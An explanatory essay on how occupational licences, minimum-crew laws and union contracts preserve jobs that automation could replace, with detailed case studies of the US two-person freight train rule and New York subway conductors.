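# How licensing, staffing laws and union agreements keep people in jobs that machines could do

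## Why a job can outlast the technology that could replace it

Some jobs survive after a machine can do the work because a law, licence, payment rule or labour agreement requires a person. A railway may have to put two people on each freight train. A company may need a chartered accountant to sign its accounts, even if software prepared every figure in them. Similar rules exist in medicine, shipping, law and aviation, and many of them predate the machines.

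Licensing, staffing laws and union agreements differ widely in how many jobs they preserve. Some rules set the number of people who must work on each machine, while others require only that a qualified person approve a machine's output, and one person may be able to approve a great deal of it. Some of the jobs attributed to these rules would exist without them, because employers often have their own reasons for keeping people.

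### Four separate questions

Whether a machine can do a task is a separate question from whether it may lawfully do it, whether using it would be profitable, and whether anyone has adopted it. Public argument about automation tends to merge these four questions. In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) object that most commentary jumps from the news that software can read a CT scan to the conclusion that radiologists are finished. A job consists of many tasks, and a machine that can do one of them may still not be adopted.

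A task is technically automatable when an existing system can do it to the required standard, whether or not the law allows anyone to use the system that way. Measures of what AI can do often set a lower bar. The AI company Anthropic compared ratings of what language models could do with records of how people use its own model, Claude, at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, the ratings put 94% of tasks within reach, while use of Claude covered 33%. The gap is real, but its size means little because the ratings count a task as within reach if a model could make it at least twice as fast, even if a person is still needed. The ratings also reflect the models of early 2023, and the usage figures cover only one company's product. Anthropic lists legal constraints and human checks among the likely causes of the gap, alongside the limits of the models and the need for special software.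 One of its examples is authorising drug refills, which the ratings treat as fully feasible but which Anthropic had not seen Claude do. Prescribing law may well be the reason, but usage data alone is not enough to establish this.

The law can prevent a machine from replacing a worker, however good the machine becomes. India's Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 requires a driver to keep a vehicle under "effective control", and Ravindran and colleagues report that legal commentators read this as ruling out cars with no driver at all.

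Whether automation pays depends as much on how accurate a task has to be as on wages. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) modelled 420 tasks that depend on sight, across 263 occupations, and asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate each task has to be. Good accuracy is fairly cheap to reach, but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more, so a firm often does best to automate part of a task and pay a person to do the rest. For a single firm building its own system, automation would pay for only about 11% of these tasks, measured by the wages attached to them. The share rises sharply when one supplier can spread the development cost over every firm with the same task. The 11% therefore applies to one technology and one way of buying it, but firms may more generally keep people beside machines even when no rule requires it.

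Adoption can lag even where the other three answers are favourable. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the files in which users of the code-sharing site GitHub set up their AI agents, found that the occupations best placed to automate their work are not the ones doing it. The study suggests that something other than technical feasibility governs adoption at the top of the labour market. Licensing could be the reason, but so could habit or fear of a lawsuit.

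### Rival explanations, and a test

People may keep a job that a machine seems able to do for at least five reasons. One is that a rule protects the job. Another is that the technology falls short in practice. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. By May 2025, its chief executive had admitted that the push to use AI had lowered quality, and the company was recruiting people again, although no law required it to.

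The job may also include other tasks, which expand to fill the time the machine frees, though what remains can become too small or too scattered to make up a full job. Demand for the work may grow because a lower price attracts new buyers. Customers may also prefer a person. Ravindran and colleagues relay reports from Indian financial firms that sales of large loans and expensive insurance fall when an AI voice makes the call, but they found no audited figures, and such a preference could fade as customers get used to the voice.

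Several of these reasons can apply at once, as they do for radiologists. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* attributes the job's survival to software that underperforms in real hospitals, legal and insurance hurdles, radiologists' other duties, and rising demand.

A rule, rather than some other factor, explains why a job survives if the employer would cut the job once the rule was removed, with the technology, wage, customers and volume of work unchanged. If the employer would keep the job anyway, the rule has no effect, however strict its wording. Suppose a driver earns $5,000 a year and a self-driving system costs $40,000 a year. Repealing a law that requires drivers would not put any of them out of work, because the system costs eight times as much as a driver.

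A rule often accounts for only some of the jobs it covers. If an employer must keep ten people but would otherwise keep four, the rule accounts for six of the jobs. Two rules, such as a statute and a union contract, may protect the same job, so that removing either one changes nothing but removing both eliminates the job. In that case, it makes sense to test them together. A rule may also have discouraged anyone from developing the machine, in which case repealing it does little for years and a great deal later. Nobody can run a clean experiment on these effects, so the closest substitutes are comparisons between places with and without the rule, records from before and after a repeal, and waivers, which let one operator depart from a rule that still binds the others.

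### The arithmetic of required workers

The wording of a rule matters because it can determine whether automation saves money. Suppose a worker costs w a year and a machine that does the same work costs m a year. If a rule requires r workers for each machine, automation costs m + r·w. The employer compares this with w, the cost of having a person do the work.

Suppose a worker costs $100,000 and a machine that could do the same job costs $40,000. If the law requires one worker per machine, the employer would pay $140,000 for both. The machine only adds cost, so the employer has no reason to buy it. If the law requires only one worker for every ten machines, each machine costs $50,000 including its share of the wage, and the employer saves half. Nine in ten jobs disappear, although the occupation survives and the law still requires it.

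| Required workers per machine (r) | Cost of automating one post (m + r·w) | Saving against a $100,000 wage | Posts left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140,000 | none; $40,000 dearer | 100 (no automation) |
| 0.6 | $100,000 | zero | 100 or 60 (employer indifferent) |
| 0.33 | about $73,000 | about $27,000 | 33 |
| 0.1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 10 |
| 0 | $40,000 | $60,000 | 0 |

Automation pays when r is below 1 − m/w, which here is 0.6. This threshold rises towards 1 as machines get cheaper, but stays below 1 as long as the machine costs anything. A rule that holds r at 1 therefore keeps automation unprofitable however cheap the machine becomes, while a rule that holds r at 0.7 does so only until m drops below $30,000.

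The two main designs affect r differently. A minimum crew rule is a law or contract that fixes r by setting how many people must staff each machine, such as two per train. A sign-off rule requires a qualified person to approve each result but doesn't limit how many results one person may approve, so r falls as checking gets faster. If an accountant used to prepare 20 sets of accounts a year and can now check 200 drafted by software, r has fallen to 0.1 without any change in the law.

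Even a fixed r doesn't protect every job. The sums above assume that one machine replaces one worker. If it does the work of two, the employer compares $140,000 for the machine and its crew with $200,000 for two workers, buys the machine despite the crew rule, and cuts one of every two jobs. Because crew rules set the number of workers per machine, an employer can still cut jobs by making each machine bigger or faster. Railways can do this by running fewer, longer trains.

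In practice, r varies widely among driverless vehicles. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) call for a driver or safety officer aboard every autonomous bus, an r of 1. They allow fully driverless taxis to use remote staff, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. In the United States, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, an r of roughly 0.02. The assistants answer requests from the car's software and do not watch the cars continuously. If Chinese operators could match that figure, about 14 of every 15 remote posts would exist only because of the one-to-three ratio.

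That "if" may not hold, because Waymo counts its whole fleet, including any idle cars, but only its remote assistance staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that none of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey's questions disclosed how often remote staff step in. The Chinese ratio may also be out of date. The website Human Progress reports that regulators adopted it partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs and have since loosened it.

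### Licences, oversight laws and labour agreements

Most rules that keep people in work bind employers through one of three kinds of legal instrument, any of which can contain a crew rule or a sign-off rule.

An occupational licence is the state permission a person needs to do certain work for pay. Each licence has a legal scope of practice, the list of acts that only licence holders may perform. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?* calls unlicensed workers an "illegal substitute" for licensed ones, and a machine that performs a reserved act without a licence holder can be one too. About 20% of American workers hold a licence, twice the share who belong to a union, according to *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025). The public justification for licensing is safety, because customers cannot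 easily judge a surgeon or an electrician beforehand and mistakes can be grave. Critics object that licences shut out competitors and so raise the incomes of existing holders. Carollo and colleagues found support for both views in 150 years of state laws. Occupations whose errors do more harm were more likely to be licensed, but the chance that a state would regulate an occupation also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of a professional association being founded there. Free-market critics such as the R Street Institute would leave quality assurance to private certifiers.

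Human-in-the-loop laws require that a person make, approve or be able to overrule an automated decision. It matters which of these a law requires. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out, requires that a human be able to override a high-risk system but not that one be present. Such a duty does not fix a value of r. Supporters appeal to accountability, to the dignity of the people affected, and to the need for someone to catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, identify nine possible purposes, including a "warm body" role, in which the person is there to keep a job. They object that such a rule puts the worker's interest ahead of the patient's or the road user's, and may leave both worse served if the person makes the system less accurate. Professional associations often support these laws, as Mishal Khan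 notes in an overview of American legislation for the Social Science Research Council, but so do consumer groups, and organised labour is frequently not the sponsor.

A collective agreement is a contract between an employer and a union that sets pay and working rules, sometimes including staffing and the use of new technology. It can fix a crew size as firmly as a statute. It can also allow the employer to introduce machines but require that jobs be cut only by attrition, meaning that the employer does not replace workers who retire or leave. The usual justification is job security, since workers who stand to lose from a machine get a say in how it is introduced. Critics call the result featherbedding, meaning rules that make an employer pay for labour it does not need. The savings from automation may explain why employers and unions can still reach a deal. With the figures used above, a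 machine that needs no attendant saves $60,000 a year for each post it replaces, and an employer can offer workers part of that sum in return for giving up the crew rule. However, the agreement binds only those who sign it, so a rival firm with no union may automate at once.

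## Laws that fix a minimum crew: freight trains, trucks and airliners

A law can bind every employer in an industry, including those that have never signed a union agreement. In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national rail safety regulator, has required most trains to run with at least two crew members aboard since June 2024. On a freight train, these are normally a locomotive engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

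The federal crew rule came long after most of the job losses. Crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's ruling upholding the rule, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The jobs lost included those of locomotive firemen. No federal regulation set a minimum in those years, yet the largest freight railroads all still run two or more people on their main lines. Something other than a federal crew rule therefore kept the conductor aboard for some thirty years, possibly union contracts, state laws or the usefulness of the work.

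### From Lac-Mégantic to a federal rule

Crew size became a political issue after a crude-oil train derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The engineer, who was the only crew member, had parked the train for the night, and it had rolled away downhill. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave the area.

Supporters of a legal minimum have cited Lac-Mégantic ever since, because a second person could have helped to secure the train. But the accident is weaker evidence than it seems, because Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to it, and FRA itself later blamed the engineer's failure to follow the rules. A second person might have caught that failure, but might also have made the same mistake.

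Within a month of the disaster, FRA asked an advisory committee to review crew sizes. While the committee deliberated, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from spreading. The committee's working group had not agreed on anything by its April 2014 deadline.

FRA proposed a two-person minimum in March 2016, with exceptions for operations it thought posed little risk. It conceded in the proposal that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger crews. It based its case on the two derailments and on six research reports, none of which showed that trains with one-person crews had more accidents. The reports described the engineer and conductor as a "joint cognitive system" and discussed fatigue, teamwork and the mental demands of new train-control technology.

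In May 2019, during the first Trump administration, FRA withdrew the proposal because it lacked such evidence. It said existing one-person operations had raised no serious safety concerns, and it thought a lone engineer with a well-planned emergency procedure could have matched the crew's response at Casselton. It also thought a fixed crew size would hold back automation, which it expected to reduce human error. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reports that Ron Batory, then the agency's head, cited a study by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman that found no concrete evidence in favour of two-person crews. The Association of American Railroads, the large railroads' trade body, had commissioned the study.

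FRA also tried to use the withdrawal to stop states from setting their own minimums. In 2021 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out the withdrawal, holding that this attempt amounted to a nationwide one-person crew rule, which the agency had neither properly proposed nor justified.

Under the Biden administration, FRA tried again in July 2022. It received about 13,500 comments, of which more than 98.5% supported a minimum, though that share reflects who chose to comment more than it reflects accident rates. The final rule of April 2024 dropped the draft's flat ban on one-person crews for trains carrying certain hazardous materials, but it set a stricter test for approval. A railroad seeking to use a one-person crew now had to show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than one with two people, while the draft had required only that it be consistent with railroad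 safety.

### Who has to be on the train

The federal rule *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (eCFR, 2024) requires that each train be "assigned a minimum of two crewmembers". The one who isn't driving may ride outside the cab but must stay on the train, except when briefly on the ground to do a task, and must be able to communicate directly with the engineer.

In their comments on the rule, large railroads raised the alternative of ground-based conductors, who work from outside the train and could each serve several trains. If each covered four, a train would need 1.25 workers instead of 2, and three in four conductors' jobs could be cut. FRA's requirement to ride along rules this out unless the agency approves it case by case.

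A railroad's size and cargo determine how easily it can cut a train's crew to one person. American regulators sort freight railroads into Class I (the largest), Class II (regional lines) and Class III (about 600 short lines).

| Freight operation | What the railroad must do to use one person |
|---|---|
| Class II or III, already running with one person for two years before June 2024 | Notify FRA and meet safety conditions; may keep carrying the listed hazardous materials |
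| Class II or III, new, without those materials | Notify FRA before starting and meet the same conditions |
| Class II or III, new, with those materials | Obtain special approval |
| Class I | Obtain special approval, outside a few narrow exceptions |
| Any train being loaded or unloaded on closed-off track at 10 mph or less | Nothing further, if the work meets the exception's terms |

The listed cargoes include 20 or more loaded tank cars of specified hazardous materials, and even a single carload of material the government considers security-sensitive. Passenger trains, tourist trains, work trains and locomotives running without cars have separate exceptions.

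The safety conditions cover some of what a second crew member would do. The railroad must write procedures for derailments, chemical leaks, a disabled train, an incapacitated engineer and a request from an ambulance crew to clear a blocked crossing, and must state how long help will take to arrive. It must keep in radio or wireless contact with the engineer and decide when to start a search if the engineer stops responding. It must also fit an alerter, which sounds an alarm when the engineer hasn't used the controls for a period and then stops the train.

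The rule does not cover trains controlled by a remote control operator, a person who runs the locomotive from outside the cab. This exclusion depends on there being an operator, so a train driven by software alone would not obviously qualify. Railroads can seek special approval to cut a crew from two people to one, but that procedure does not cover trains with no crew. A railroad that wanted to run such trains on its main line would probably need a waiver or a new regulation.

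### How a railroad asks for approval

A petition for special approval must describe the operation in detail, including the line's gradients, level crossings, speeds and surroundings, the length and weight of the trains, and how many hours a lone engineer would work. It must also include a risk assessment and five years of accident records, if the operation is that old.

The railroad begins the risk assessment by listing every task needed to prepare a train, drive it and secure it after it stops. It assigns each task to the lone crew member, another employee or equipment. It then identifies any hazard that is new or greater than it would be with two people, and rates how likely and how severe the resulting accident would be. Finally, it sets out remedies, recalculates the risks and offers evidence that the operation would be at least as safe as one with a two-person crew.

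This is in effect a list of the parts of a conductor's job that could technically be automated on a particular line. But the ratings can be in words instead of numbers, and FRA has no measured difference between one-person and two-person crews to compare them with, so much depends on the agency's judgement. The railroads told the Eleventh Circuit that the standard was virtually impossible to meet. The majority dismissed this as speculation, although FRA's lawyer had told the judges that the agency expected two people to remain the norm.

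First Coast Railroad, a short line in Florida and Georgia, is one of the companies seeking approval to run trains with one-person crews. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026) announced the company's request on 14 April 2026 and invited comments until 14 May. A railroad of that size can normally start using one-person crews just by notifying FRA, unless its trains carry the listed hazardous materials, so the petition presumably concerns such cargo.

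On the last day for comments, the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, urged the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to refuse First Coast Railroad's petition for a one-person train crew (*FRA Should Reject First Coast Railroad's Petition for One Person Train Crew*, 2026). The department speaks for 39 unions, including those of the engineers and conductors affected. It sent a similar letter about the Georgia Central Railway, which had petitioned the agency at the same time.

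FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving a petition. For First Coast, that would have meant a decision by mid-August 2026 at the latest, but a petition that FRA has not decided by its deadline stays pending. A railroad that wins approval must report its accidents, injuries, hours worked and miles run every year. FRA can attach conditions to the approval and can reopen the case if the reports raise concerns. The railroad also needs new approval before it makes any change that may affect safety. Approval is therefore much less secure than a repeal would be, and a railroad deciding whether to stop hiring conductors has to allow for the chance of losing it.

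### What the safety evidence can and cannot show

FRA argues for a second person mainly because of what that person can do when something goes wrong. A conductor can apply hand brakes, spot an engineer's mistake, help find a fault or take over if the engineer falls ill. When a stopped train blocks a crossing, the conductor can help open it for an ambulance, and after a derailment can tell firefighters what the cars contain. One former engineer testified that when a child on the track ignored the horn and bell, the conductor saved the child's life by running out onto the nose of the locomotive as a visible warning.

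Such accounts show that a second person sometimes changes the outcome, but not how often, and a lone engineer's uneventful trips produce no such accounts. When the Federal Railroad Administration introduced its final rule in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), it acknowledged that it did not have enough data to estimate the benefits in dollars.

It did have figures on accidents in general. Those caused by human error rose from 0.95 per million train-miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022, an increase of 41%, and their share of all train accidents went from 38.5% to 45.6%. FRA also counted accidents on main tracks that came from the way crews handled trains or the way railroads assembled them. There were 28 in 2013 and between 36 and 77 a year from 2018 to 2022. (The agency gives the top of that range as a 75% increase. It is 175%.)

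None of these figures separates trains with one person from trains with two. Since most trains had at least two people aboard throughout, the increase must have occurred largely on trains that already met the later two-person rule. The increase may be a reason to be careful about any big change in how railroads operate, but it isn't evidence that one-person crews make more mistakes. If anything, it shows that a second person was not enough to stop errors from becoming more common.

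Longer trains are a better argument in principle for a second crew member. Some Class I trains now stretch for nearly three miles, which makes them harder to handle and means a lone engineer has to walk a long way to inspect a fault. But Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting in the Eleventh Circuit, traced FRA's claim that trains had recently grown longer to a study with data from 2008 to 2017. FRA already had those years behind it when it decided in 2019 that it had no case for a rule. Branch also objected that FRA never explained how a second person would reduce the added risk.

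In reply, the railroads cite technology and the record of small lines. Positive train control, an automatic braking system that the law now requires on many routes, can prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, and movements through a wrongly set switch or into a work zone. FRA answered that the system sometimes fails or is out of service, and that it does not perform eight of a conductor's safety functions. Automatic braking prevents some of the accidents a second person might have prevented, but it does almost none of the conductor's work after a breakdown or derailment.

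The good record of small railroads is hard to interpret because serious accidents are rare. At the national rate for 2022, a line that runs 100,000 train-miles a year would have an accident caused by human error only about once every seven and a half years, and would have roughly a three-in-four chance of having none in any two years. Even if one-person operation doubled the risk, two years without such an accident would still be more likely than not. This weakens both the railroads' argument from experience and FRA's decision to treat two years of operation as a useful safety record.

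FRA could have collected better data. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that FRA record how many people were in the controlling cab at the time of an accident and use the results to judge crew-size rules. The accident form already had a field for the number of crew members on the train. The annual reports that the 2024 rule requires will add information, but only about operations that FRA has already judged to be safe, so they won't show how a typical railroad would fare with one-person crews.

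FRA's most precise description of an accident is of a lone engineer collapsing while the train keeps moving. The agency said the rule could make this less likely, although no such accident had yet happened. But the rule's remedy for this danger is the alerter, which can stop a train without a second person aboard, so this benefit supports a rule about equipment more clearly than a rule about crews.

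The court's decision does not settle the safety question, because American courts give agencies wide latitude on such matters. Two of the three judges held that FRA had acted reasonably on the evidence it had, that an agency may take precautions before many accidents have happened, and that the railroads had offered nothing to show that crew size makes no difference. In Branch's view, FRA had once called the same research insufficient and now called it sufficient without saying why. Her argument is stronger on the narrower question of what the research measures, since nobody has shown how much safer a second person makes a freight train, or that the effect is zero.

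### What the rule costs, and how many jobs depend on it

In 2016 FRA estimated that its first proposal would cost up to $27.7 million over ten years. For the final rule it estimated $6.6 million, mainly for paperwork, alerters and risk assessments, and included nothing for the wages of second crew members. It reasoned that railroads already using two people would see no change, and that those wanting to use one could apply for approval.

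Branch called it absurd to require labour and ignore its cost. A railroad that fails to win approval must keep paying a conductor it would otherwise not employ, and even one that succeeds must pay while it waits. The majority replied that the railroads had produced no usable estimate themselves, and that leaving out wages explained little of the fall in the estimated cost since 2016. After allowing for exceptions, the earlier estimate had included only $2.01 million for second crew members over the ten years.

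That sum would pay for about three full-time workers across the country, assuming a wage of $100,000 a year and the 7% discount rate behind the estimate. If FRA's 2016 forecast was right, hardly any railroad was about to remove its conductors, and the rule would have protected almost no one. The large railroads plainly disagreed, since they told the court that lost labour savings were the biggest cost of the 2024 rule.

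FRA justified the rule as a precaution against a major shift to one-person crews, but estimated its costs as though that shift would not happen. The possibility of special approval only partly reconciles these positions. How many conductors keep their jobs because of the rule depends on how many railroads would switch to one-person crews without it, and how soon. Neither FRA nor the industry has given a credible estimate of this.

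Railroads can still cut crews under the rule by running fewer, longer trains. Combining two 75-car trains into one 150-car train reduces the crew needed from four people to two. The savings grow with the cost of the second crew member, so the rule gives railroads another reason to run long trains, even though FRA defended it partly by citing the dangers of such trains.

### Repeal efforts and state laws

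Party politics only partly explains the rule's history. The first Trump administration withdrew the 2016 proposal, but the second defended the 2024 rule. At a hearing in June 2025, a Justice Department lawyer argued for it alongside counsel for the largest rail union, according to SMART-TD (2025), the union's transportation division. Yet that month FRA had 57 deregulatory efforts under way and a target of scrapping ten rules for every new one, according to Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025). David Fink, the nominee to run the agency, was a former executive of short-line railroads.

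The court still upheld the rule, by two votes to one, on 11 August 2026. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, then gave President Trump's administration "full credit" and thanked Fink by name. The two railroad associations that had brought the case told FreightWaves that they were considering their options. Other opponents object to how the rule was made as well as to what it requires. In *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, the National Taxpayers Union complains that FRA imposed a minimum that Congress had refused to legislate. The Train Crew Choice Act, a bill in Congress, is an attempt to repeal the rule.

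The unions concluded from 2019 that a later administration can withdraw a regulation without asking Congress, so BLET wants the two-person minimum written into statute. It also wants the law to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor. The current rule requires two crew members, and FRA says only that the second will typically be a conductor. BLET's version would combine a crew rule with something close to an occupational licence, because it would protect a particular trade as well as the number of people aboard.

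State laws complicate any repeal of the federal rule. Several states require two-person crews, and FRA expects its rule to override them, arguing that railroads should not face a different standard in each state. While the federal rule stands, the state laws add little. If it were repealed, they could apply again unless the repeal also barred states from acting. FRA tried to bar them in 2019 and lost. A coalition of sixteen states supported the federal rule in court, which suggests that many would not leave crew size to the railroads.

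Repealing the federal rule alone might therefore change nothing for a conductor in a state with its own crew minimum. The state laws could also have provided the evidence missing from the dispute, since researchers could compare accident records in states with and without them. But FRA admitted that it had little insight into any data on how those laws had affected safety.

### What changes with trucks and airliners

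The railroads also fear competition from trucks. During the 2022 consultation, their association submitted a study to warn that automation could give trucking companies lower labour costs than railroads if trains had to keep two people. The court gave the study little weight because it assumed a mandatory crew of two with no exceptions. The railroads' concern still shows why the same kind of rule has different effects on different vehicles.

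A 150-car freight train with a crew of two has one worker for every 75 cars, while a truck has one driver for each load. Leaving aside differences in speed and capacity, requiring a driver in every truck costs far more per load than requiring a second person on a long train, because dropping the conductor from a 150-car train saves only one worker's pay spread over 150 cars. The truck rule therefore protects many more jobs for the same amount of freight, and a trucking company gains far more from getting rid of it. If trucks ran without drivers, railroads would lose most of their advantage in crew costs, whether their trains carried one person or two.

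A conductor costs fifteen times as much per car on a ten-car train as on a 150-car train. This helps explain why short-line railroads adopted one-person crews early, and why FRA's exceptions for them matter more to their finances than the total cost estimates suggest.

The laws are also worded differently. The American train rule states how many crew members a train must have, while India's Motor Vehicles Act appears to protect drivers by assuming that a vehicle has one. Such an assumption may leave a law with no procedure for exceptions, because its drafters did not anticipate driverless vehicles. A manufacturer then has to persuade a legislature to change the definition of a driver, whereas a railroad under the FRA's rule can apply for an exception on a single line.

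In crew costs, an airliner is more like a long train than a truck. Where the law requires two pilots in every cockpit, an airline can spread their pay over more seats by flying a larger aircraft, as a railroad does by adding cars. A major argument for the second pilot is that the first may become incapacitated. An alerter can stop a train on the track if the engineer stops responding, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so any machine that replaced the second pilot would have to be able to land the plane.

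## Metro trains: why some lines still carry a second worker

A metro train, unlike an airliner, can stop when something goes wrong, and help is usually no further than the next station. Paris runs some metro lines without drivers. Most New York City subway trains still carry two workers, an operator who drives and a conductor who rides in the middle, works the doors and helps passengers in an emergency.

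A union contract explains the difference much better than technology does, since some of New York's trains can already drive themselves. In 2025 the state legislature tried to put the same protection into law.

### What staff do at each grade of automation

Railway engineers classify metro lines by grade of automation, a scale from 0 to 4 based on how much of a train's operation machines handle.

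| Grade | What the machine does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A driver runs the train by sight |
| 1 | Brakes if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast | A driver controls the speed, the stops and the doors |
| 2 | Drives from one station to the next | A driver in the cab sees to the doors, starts the train, watches the track and takes over after a fault |
| 3 | Drives, with nobody in the cab | An attendant aboard looks after the passengers, may close the doors, and can drive after a fault |
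| 4 | Runs the whole trip | Nobody has to be aboard; staff watch from a control room and travel to any train that breaks down |

This scale does not cover conductors, so a line at grade 2 can carry two workers even though a line at grade 1 can run with only a driver. New York's L and 7 lines have signals that let the trains drive themselves, but an operator and a conductor still ride aboard, as four business and watchdog groups noted in Reinvent Albany's *Please veto A4873/S4091, prohibiting MTA use of one-person train operation* (2025).

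One-person train operation, with a driver and no conductor, mostly reassigns the conductor's work. The driver takes over the doors, and recordings replace live announcements. It doesn't require a self-driving train, and Paris adopted it in 1968.

The hard part of running a train with one worker is seeing every door before departure. New York's longest trains measure about 183 metres, so a conductor in the middle has to look along some 90 metres in each direction, while a lone operator at the front has to check the full length. On a train of five 60-foot cars, the operator has only about 90 metres to check. Short trains are therefore the easiest to convert to one-person operation, and long ones need cameras or mirrors, especially where the platform curves.

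Automation has already shrunk New York's subway crews once. Until the 1920s, each car needed a worker to open the doors by hand, according to *Impeding Progress, Costing Riders*, a statement by Effective Transit Alliance, which campaigns for better transit in the city. New equipment then allowed one person to work all the doors on a train. The subway used the labour it saved to run more trains outside the rush hour, and by the 1930s the whole system had two-person crews.

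### How unusual New York is

In November 2025 the Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, published a short study, *How Many People Does It Take to Operate a Train?* The researchers looked up the crew size on more than 400 subway and commuter rail lines in 36 cities. According to the NYU Marron Institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways*, fewer than 6.25% of the lines, or about 25, used two-person crews, and the rest had one operator or none.

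Some accounts give the sample as 270 lines, but the institute's own figure is more than 400. The lower figure appeared in Reinvent Albany's *94% of World’s Subways Operated by One Person*, which also called the lines the world's biggest, and news outlets repeated the number. Reinvent Albany soon changed it to 400, the figure Fauss (2025) used in testimony to the transit authority's board, *Gov. Hochul Must Veto Wasteful, Politically-Motivated Bill Requiring Two Train Operators*.

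The phrase "94% of the world's subways" is also too broad. The 14 countries the institute names do not include the United States, Russia, India, Mexico or Brazil, which all have large metros. The figure also counts lines, so a city with fifteen lines has fifteen times the weight of a city with one. A fuller sample might change the percentage, but it would have to be very different to make two-person crews normal.

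The bigger limitation is that the study counted workers, not injuries. It can show that other cities run trains without conductors, but not whether those trains are as safe. The researchers are also not neutral. Eric Goldwyn, who led the study, later co-signed a letter to legislators opposing mandatory conductors. His position doesn't affect the count, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to treat the recommendations as one side's case.

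The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state body that runs the New York subway, concedes in its *Annual Performance Metrics Report* (2021) that two-person crews are a large part of the reason its labour costs are above average. It defends the crews on the grounds that its trains are much longer than those of most peers, and that riders and elected officials have "strongly and consistently" asked to keep both workers.

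Train length is a weak argument for keeping a second worker on New York's trains. In *New York Isn't Special* (Pedestrian Observations, 2025), Alon Levy, a transit researcher who worked on the study, lists longer trains elsewhere. Some in Tokyo reach 200 metres, and those on the RER A, a line across Paris, measure 220. London's trains are more crowded than New York's at their peak, and the tightest curves on Line 1 of the Paris metro are about as sharp as New York's. Levy also compares a peak of 30,000 passengers an hour on New York's 4 and 5 trains with 55,000 on the RER A. That comparison overstates the difference between the cities, because another New York tunnel carried 52,600 an hour in 1989, according to the Effective Transit Alliance. Still, none of the physical features the MTA and the union cite is unique to New York. The support of riders and politicians may be unique to the city,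 and it has influenced the outcome more than those features have.

### Three decades of trying to remove the conductor

MTA managers considered one-person trains as early as 1962, according to *The Track to Fiscal Stability* (Armlovich, 2021), a report for the Citizens Budget Commission, a New York fiscal watchdog. They first ran them on the shuttles, short lines with short trains, in 1996 or 1997. A more ambitious trial followed in 2005 on the L, a full-length line, and news reports often mistakenly give that year as the start of the practice.

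For the L trial, the MTA put cameras on every platform and screens where the operator could see them. The trains worked, but after several months an arbitrator ruled that the MTA had not properly bargained with the Transport Workers Union over the change, and the conductors returned. Workers World's *TWU Local 100 fights for jobs & riders’ safety* (2006), a partisan pro-union account, describes the ruling as barring one-person trains beyond their limited use at the time.

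The MTA then offered the union a few concessions, including a $2 premium for the operators, and by late 2008 the union had tentatively agreed to one-person trains on the L and the 7, according to Empire Center's *MTA TWU contract the tale of one person train operation*. The authority withdrew its request for the change before the contract arbitration ended. It had expected the union to make concessions on health care in exchange, according to a New York Times report of August 2009 that BLET reprinted, but the arbitrators found no evidence of such a bargain, and the MTA got neither the one-person trains nor the health care concessions.

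Armlovich estimates that the change was worth roughly half a percent on the annual wage increase for the whole union. The MTA could have removed the conductors from two lines for that amount, but it walked away because it thought it could get a better deal. So the contract was not the only thing that prevented the change in 2009.

In 2018 the MTA extended one-person operation to the G and M lines at weekends and late at night, when trains are shorter. It made no further progress in the 2023 contract talks. John Samuelsen, the union's international president, said the MTA had failed "because the TWU is not giving it to you," according to the Citizens Budget Commission's *Stabilized, for Now* (2023).

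### The 2025 bill and the veto

Since 1995, Albany legislators had repeatedly introduced bills to require conductors. They passed one in June 2025, by 144 votes to 0 in the Assembly and 57 to 2 in the Senate. It required a conductor on any subway train with more than two cars, which would have applied to almost every train the MTA was running with one person, including four-car overnight trains.

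Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025. She objected that it would cost up to $10 million a year, reduce service and keep the MTA from getting the full benefit of new trains and signals (Lassen, 2025, *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*). She also rejected the safety argument, writing that "OPTO [one-person train operation] is safe" (Jefferson, *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*). The legislature had more than enough votes to override her, but NYU Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor* records no attempt to do so.

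The veto did not take conductors off any trains. John Chiarello, president of Local 100, the union's New York branch, responded that "our contract prohibits the further unilateral expansion of the practice". Because the clause bars only unilateral expansion, the MTA can keep the one-person trains it has and add more if the union agrees. The bill would have set a fixed minimum that neither side could bargain away.

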